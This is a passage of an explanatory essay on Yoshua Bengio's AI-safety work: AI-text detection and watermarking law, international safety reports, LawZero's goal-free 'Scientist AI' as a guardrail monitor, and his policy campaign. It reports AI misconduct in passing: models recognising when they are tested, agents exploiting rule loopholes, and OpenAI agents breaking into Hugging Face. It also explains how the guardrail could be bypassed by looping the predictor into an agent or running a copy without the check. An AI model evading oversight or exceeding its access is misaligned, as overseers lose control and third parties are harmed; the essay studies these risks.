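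They did not set an accuracy threshold either. They wanted regulators to decide what error rates were acceptable when interpreting the law, including how many false accusations to allow, and to revise those rates as technology changed. Developers would have to measure their detectors' error rates on human and AI samples that had not been used to train them.

For open models, the proposal relied on the fact that most derive from a few well-known ones. If those came with detection tools and a licence that required users to keep them, many of the models derived from them might comply. The paper conceded that state-sponsored groups and similar actors would not, and left them to ordinary policing.

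### Detection and the law in late 2026

The European Union has since adopted a similar duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act, which Knott and colleagues quote in the 2024 article, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. AI systems are exempt if they only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

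The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines clarify that providers must both mark content and make it detectable. These requirements are close to what Knott and colleagues wanted, but the article does not require a developer to demonstrate its detector before release, and the phrase "technically feasible" could allow a weak one.

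A code of practice fills in some of the detail. Independent experts wrote it, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and the Commission published it on 10 June. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies that sign it still benefit because regulators will focus on whether they follow it, according to the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026).

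California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later amended it to start on 2 August 2026. The act is closer to the 2023 proposal in that it explicitly requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool. But it covers images, video and audio, and not text, which was the report's main subject.

Text is also where the technical dispute is sharpest. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that watermarking must make writing worse because almost any change to a sentence is noticeable, whereas images contain visual noise that can hide a pattern. This seems too strong, since a writer can often choose between several equally good words. Uuk (2026) also reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing. Goedecke makes a better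 point about detectors that work without a watermark. People sometimes write like a chatbot by accident, but they are much less likely to reproduce a watermark that way.

Mixed authorship has become a practical problem. In August 2026, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its model Claude. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that the watermark also flags text Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. A reader who knows only that a text carries the mark therefore cannot tell how much of it a person wrote. Someone can also publish an entirely AI-written article without a visible label.

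Public access to detectors is also poor. Ball (2026) argued in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people would not be able to access the tools that read the marks. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check texts when the grace period ended on 2 December. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who formerly worked at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools. Knott and colleagues had wanted such a tool to exist before a model's release, but these companies released their models first.

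Verfassungsblog (2026) considers the code's answers to several questions sensible, but makes the more basic criticism that the Act treats detection as a technical problem companies can fix. It argues that detection depends on context and politics, and that regulators, companies and others need to keep working on it together. The essay example supports part of this, since the same detector deserves more trust in some classrooms than in others.

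### Did the report influence these laws?

In an undated slide deck, *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Knott wrote that the EU had incorporated the proposal into the AI Act. He also thought the proposal had probably influenced Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which asked officials to study watermarking and detection. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

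The evidence that the proposal influenced the EU's AI Act is suggestive at best. In the October article, Knott and colleagues wrote that the European Parliament had referred to their proposal in an amendment about disclosing AI-generated content. But the Parliament adopted that amendment on 14 June 2023, before the July report came out. Knott and colleagues may have shared their ideas earlier, and they thank Commission officials for useful discussions. An explanatory passage in the final Act also mentions logging, the method they thought others had neglected. However, China had required providers to mark AI content in 2022, and the pause letter had called for watermarking, so lawmakers could have found the idea elsewhere.

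Knott links the executive order to the report because Bengio and Russell testified at the Senate hearing in July 2023 and the hearing fed into the order. Russell did promote the GPAI proposal there, but seven AI companies had already promised the White House the previous week to develop watermarks for audio and images. Nobody independent of the authors appears to have traced either measure to the report.

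### Does the report connect Bengio's two periods?

The proposal's procedure most strongly suggests a link to Bengio's later safety advocacy. The 2021 social media project proposed measuring the effects of systems already in use. Two years later, its leaders wanted developers to demonstrate a detection tool before release, much as Bengio wants proof before release for catastrophic risk. Knott and colleagues also suggested that AI might be near the start of an S-curve, with a long period of rapid progress ahead, and that many risks would grow as models matched or exceeded people at using language. They cited the pause letter and presented their rule as one part of the oversight it called for. They also named the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, as a model for international regulation.

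But the harms described in the proposal were deception, disinformation, fraud and cheating. It cited nuclear oversight mainly to show that countries can agree on rules for a lucrative technology. It called arms control a more distant comparison because foundation models "don't pose direct risks to life and limb". That month, Bengio told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that people without expertise had already coaxed GPT-4 into advising on how to design pandemic-grade pathogens. The word "direct" may reconcile the two statements, since a person would still have to make the pathogen. Even so, Bengio would probably not have described the risks that way in a text of his own.

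Knott and Pedreschi led the project, as they had in 2021, and the report grew out of the project's concern with social media. The October article, which the authors said reflected their current view, no longer mentions the S-curve, the pause letter or nuclear oversight, and compares the rule to food labelling instead. The proposal stayed intact even though the article left out nearly everything that resembled Bengio's new concerns.

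The rule would also do little to address those concerns. A detector can show that a model wrote instructions for making a virus, but the instructions would still work. A misaligned model could meet the requirement as easily as a safe one.

Bengio made the connection himself in his Senate testimony. His twelve additional ideas for regulation included identifying AI-generated content to users, licensing highly capable systems and limiting what they can do on the internet. He wanted to reduce the influence of AI systems on people's opinions, whether or not malicious people controlled the systems. In this argument, a label helps protect people from manipulation by an AI that has escaped control, a possibility absent from the July report. But labelling was only one of the twelve ideas, and his three main recommendations were regulation, safety research and defences against rogue AI.

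According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Bengio supported watermarking at the hearing and said that penalties for "counterfeiting humans" should be at least as high as for counterfeiting money. But he also said that not everyone would obey a watermarking law, and that people could cheaply retrain a published model to act as an online troll. He said he didn't know how to fix this, then suggested that governments stop companies from publishing more large models. A working detector would not have answered his objection about published models, because anyone with a copy could try to remove the watermark.

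## What Bengio has argued for and built since 2023

Bengio now works on catastrophic risk by chairing international scientific assessments of AI, leading research on an AI without goals of its own, and campaigning for governments and researchers to slow the race between companies. The assessments carry the authority of many experts, while the research depends on its arguments and results and the campaign largely on his own reputation and judgement.

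### Chairing the international assessments

The British government launched the first assessment, a "state-of-the-science" report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Bengio was to lead it, as Hemmadi reported in *Montreal’s Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* (2023). Other academics would contribute, and delegates from the participating governments would advise him. The report was to inform policymaking, first by the 29 governments, including those of the United States and China, that had just agreed to cooperate more closely on AI safety.

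The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), Bengio led 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and the British government provided the secretariat. The report divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and the wider effects of mass adoption, such as job losses and reduced privacy. It classed loss of control as a malfunction, along with bias and unreliability. It also advised policymakers to watch the development of AI agents.

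The 2026 edition drew on 100 experts. It found that AI's growing scientific ability had increased the threat of new biological weapons and that attackers were using AI more often in real cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Testing models before release was also getting harder because the models more often recognised that they were being tested. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until that year.

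Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. According to Mila, its 40 experts come from 37 countries and serve as individuals. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel concluded that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It considered the evidence on AI's economic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions.

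The panel makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and Ressa wanted it to keep strictly to the evidence, and thought recommendations could politicise its work. The International AI Safety Report doesn't make specific recommendations either. As a result, governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same description of the risks.

GPAI's working group had a different mandate from the UN panel. It ran applied projects and told governments what to do, for example to pay for trials of new antibiotics. Its membership was narrower at first, because GPAI's fifteen founding members designated most of the experts. But experts on both bodies serve in a personal capacity, and neither body covers military AI.

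GPAI and the International AI Safety Report both took the UN's climate panel as a model. Hemmadi mentioned that scientists worry governments ignore the panel's conclusions, and that resource industries and the countries that host them have reportedly lobbied to tone those conclusions down. An assessment of AI could meet the same resistance, even if it makes no recommendations.

### How a Scientist AI would work

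In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts. They argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would start afresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

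Its first part, the world model, generates theories that might explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that are shorter and predict the data better. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. A theory 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and must make the observed data 1,024 times as probable to reach equal weight.

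The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. The chance is 0.1% under a theory with 90% of the weight and 50% under another with the remaining 10%. The weighted average is about 5%, but an AI that relied only on the leading theory would answer 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a common result of ordinary training, which lets a model settle on one explanation when others fit equally well. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average.

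A Scientist AI would also learn from text without imitating the people who wrote it. If a drug company wrote that its drug was safe, a Scientist AI would record only that the company wrote this, then look for explanations, such as that the drug is safe or that the company wants to sell it. A user could then ask how likely the drug is to be safe, rather than what a company would say about it.

The same estimates could serve as what the paper calls a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of that rule. If the chance exceeded a set limit, it would block the action. This would make it harder for agents to exploit the loopholes Bengio had described in 2024, because an action could be blocked even if one reading of the rule allowed it.

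### LawZero and its results so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build such a system. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million). The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to obtain computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Bengio has written that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

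LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The most important condition is that training must never depend on what happens after the predictor gives its answers. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and judge it only by how well it explains that data.

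This condition addresses an old worry about AI that only answers questions. If training rewarded a system for being right in the long run, the system might learn to make the world more predictable. Under LawZero's rule, nothing would reward it for changing the world. The rule is demanding, because even a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break it by selecting for the effects of the answers.

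The proof itself is a simple inequality:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Before any training, all possible predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If *C* were a million, the limit would be 100%, so the inequality would give no guarantee.

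The result therefore depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could help bring about a catastrophe only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and random errors would rarely line up like that. They expect *C* to be small because training gives no direct signal in favour of harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper does not measure either number for a real system. Training could also favour some property that happens to accompany dangerous behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues can only argue that this is unlikely.

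The proof doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, attacks through cleverly worded questions, or several predictors that interact. It also measures danger by what the predictor could infer from its data, so it might miss a hazard that is absent from the data. The paper specifies what its method for labelling text must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also acknowledges that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which nobody could check.

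LawZero has published other work, including a paper on whether a model could use the kind of random noise in its network to tell that it is being trained. LawZero does not appear to have released a complete Scientist AI that others could test.

### Agents as competitors and as a misuse of Scientist AI

Companies now sell agents because customers want AI that carries out tasks, whereas a Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that much valuable work needs no agent. In science, for example, the AI could suggest the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, and people could carry them out. They hope to apply this approach to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which were also in the working group's mandate. They also argue that countries would more easily agree to limit agents if they could get many of AI's benefits without them.

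Bengio and his co-authors accept that people may build powerful agents anyway, so they also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. This is the more useful reply now that agents are in wide use, but they say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with much richer companies. They also say in the paper that the methods for training the network had not yet been tried at the scale of frontier AI. As a stopgap, they suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, though these are less reliable.

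The other objection is that a user could turn the predictor into an agent. The user would ask what an agent should do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A simple program could automate this. The 2025 paper acknowledges the danger and proposes that a second copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer for possible harm. That protects a system LawZero runs on its own computers, but someone who stole or downloaded a copy could run it without the check, much as people can remove the watermark from a published model.

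The paper therefore says that technical measures need support from security, laws and international treaties. A guardrail would do little if the most reckless companies could choose not to use one. LawZero's research may show how to build safer systems, but Bengio still has to persuade governments to require them.

### What Bengio asks governments to do

Bengio made his most detailed recent demands on 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He asked countries to agree that nobody should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to monitor and report all security incidents.

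The 2023 detection rule already required developers to prove something before release. In the speech, Bengio went much further by asking for proof of safety, before training as well as before release. Requiring proof before training makes sense if a system could escape while its developer is still training or testing it. But Bengio also said that the companies have no convincing technical solutions. If he is right, developers of the most powerful systems could not pass such a test today, and his proposal would in effect halt those systems. He did not say in the speech what evidence would be enough.

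Insurance could help with smaller disasters, since insurers would charge careless companies more. It could do little about a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for, so licensing would have to be the main protection against that.

A week earlier, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Bengio had compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards, which he said society needs time to put in place. He called human extinction "an extreme" but said an attack that shut down a banking system would still be very serious.

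A treaty would depend heavily on the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, and Donald Trump had called warnings about AI "hoaxes" the day before the interview. But the companies were asking for limits. Bengio recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his at the Security Council.

In October, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for AI breaches to be made public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). The most urgent example of such a breach was from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Bengio repeated his warning in November, when CBS News described him as worried that society isn't ready (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua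 Bengio says*).

### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

Bengio was less hopeful about governments in the October 2026 letter to AI researchers. He wrote that he did not expect enough regulation in time, and asked people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. In his view, safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals, or China, would be worse.

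He did not condemn those who stay, and accepted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. Three former OpenAI employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". Tomek Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models was becoming harder to monitor, and had worked with the outside evaluator METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders could have done little of this work without the company's help.

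But the three wrote the letter after OpenAI had fired them, and they feared their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Their letter makes a good case for working inside a company that tolerates disagreement and outside scrutiny, but it also shows how quickly employees can come to doubt that their company still does.

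Employees can also put pressure on governments. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about catastrophe, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key colleagues who remained there publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon said many colleagues stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen and simply tried to do their own work as safely as possible.

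Safety work inside a company can sometimes stop a release. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests. But OpenAI released a successor in November, which is consistent with Bengio's view that such work doesn't slow the race for long.

Researchers who leave AI companies can still examine the companies' models. Benton (2026) explained his move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, arguing that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. METR still needs companies to cooperate, so it benefits from having allies inside them. If every cautious employee took Bengio's advice, the companies might have fewer people willing to let evaluators in. Bengio also had an interest in the outcome, since the letter presented LawZero as an alternative and said it needed "people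 like you".

### Assessing and campaigning at once

Bengio was already campaigning on AI risk when he took charge of the International AI Safety Report. Hemmadi wrote at the time that Bengio had repeatedly warned of existential risk and wanted companies and governments to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Hemmadi also wrote that LeCun disputed Bengio's views. So governments gave the job to someone who had taken a side in an unresolved scientific dispute. A chair can influence a report without misstating any evidence, for instance by giving more space to one danger than another.

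Bengio has tried to keep his advocacy separate from his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report. When he told Transformer in 2026 that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. The assessments also have many authors, which limits how much he alone can shape them. There is some evidence that this works, since the first International AI Safety Report treated loss of control as one risk among many, while Bengio's own speeches put it near the centre.

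It is harder for his audience to keep the roles apart. In July 2026 Bengio presented a UN report that deliberately made no recommendations. Less than three months later he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed. He did not mention the panel in the speech, but diplomats could easily have connected the two. He also has an interest through LawZero, because governments that take the reports seriously have more reason to fund his proposed solution, as Canada and Germany have done.

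A government that opposes licensing could use Bengio's campaign as an excuse to dismiss the panel's evidence. He and Ressa had left out recommendations because they wanted to avoid that kind of dispute. His campaign doesn't make the assessments wrong, and experts on catastrophic risk who have no opinion about what to do may be hard to find.
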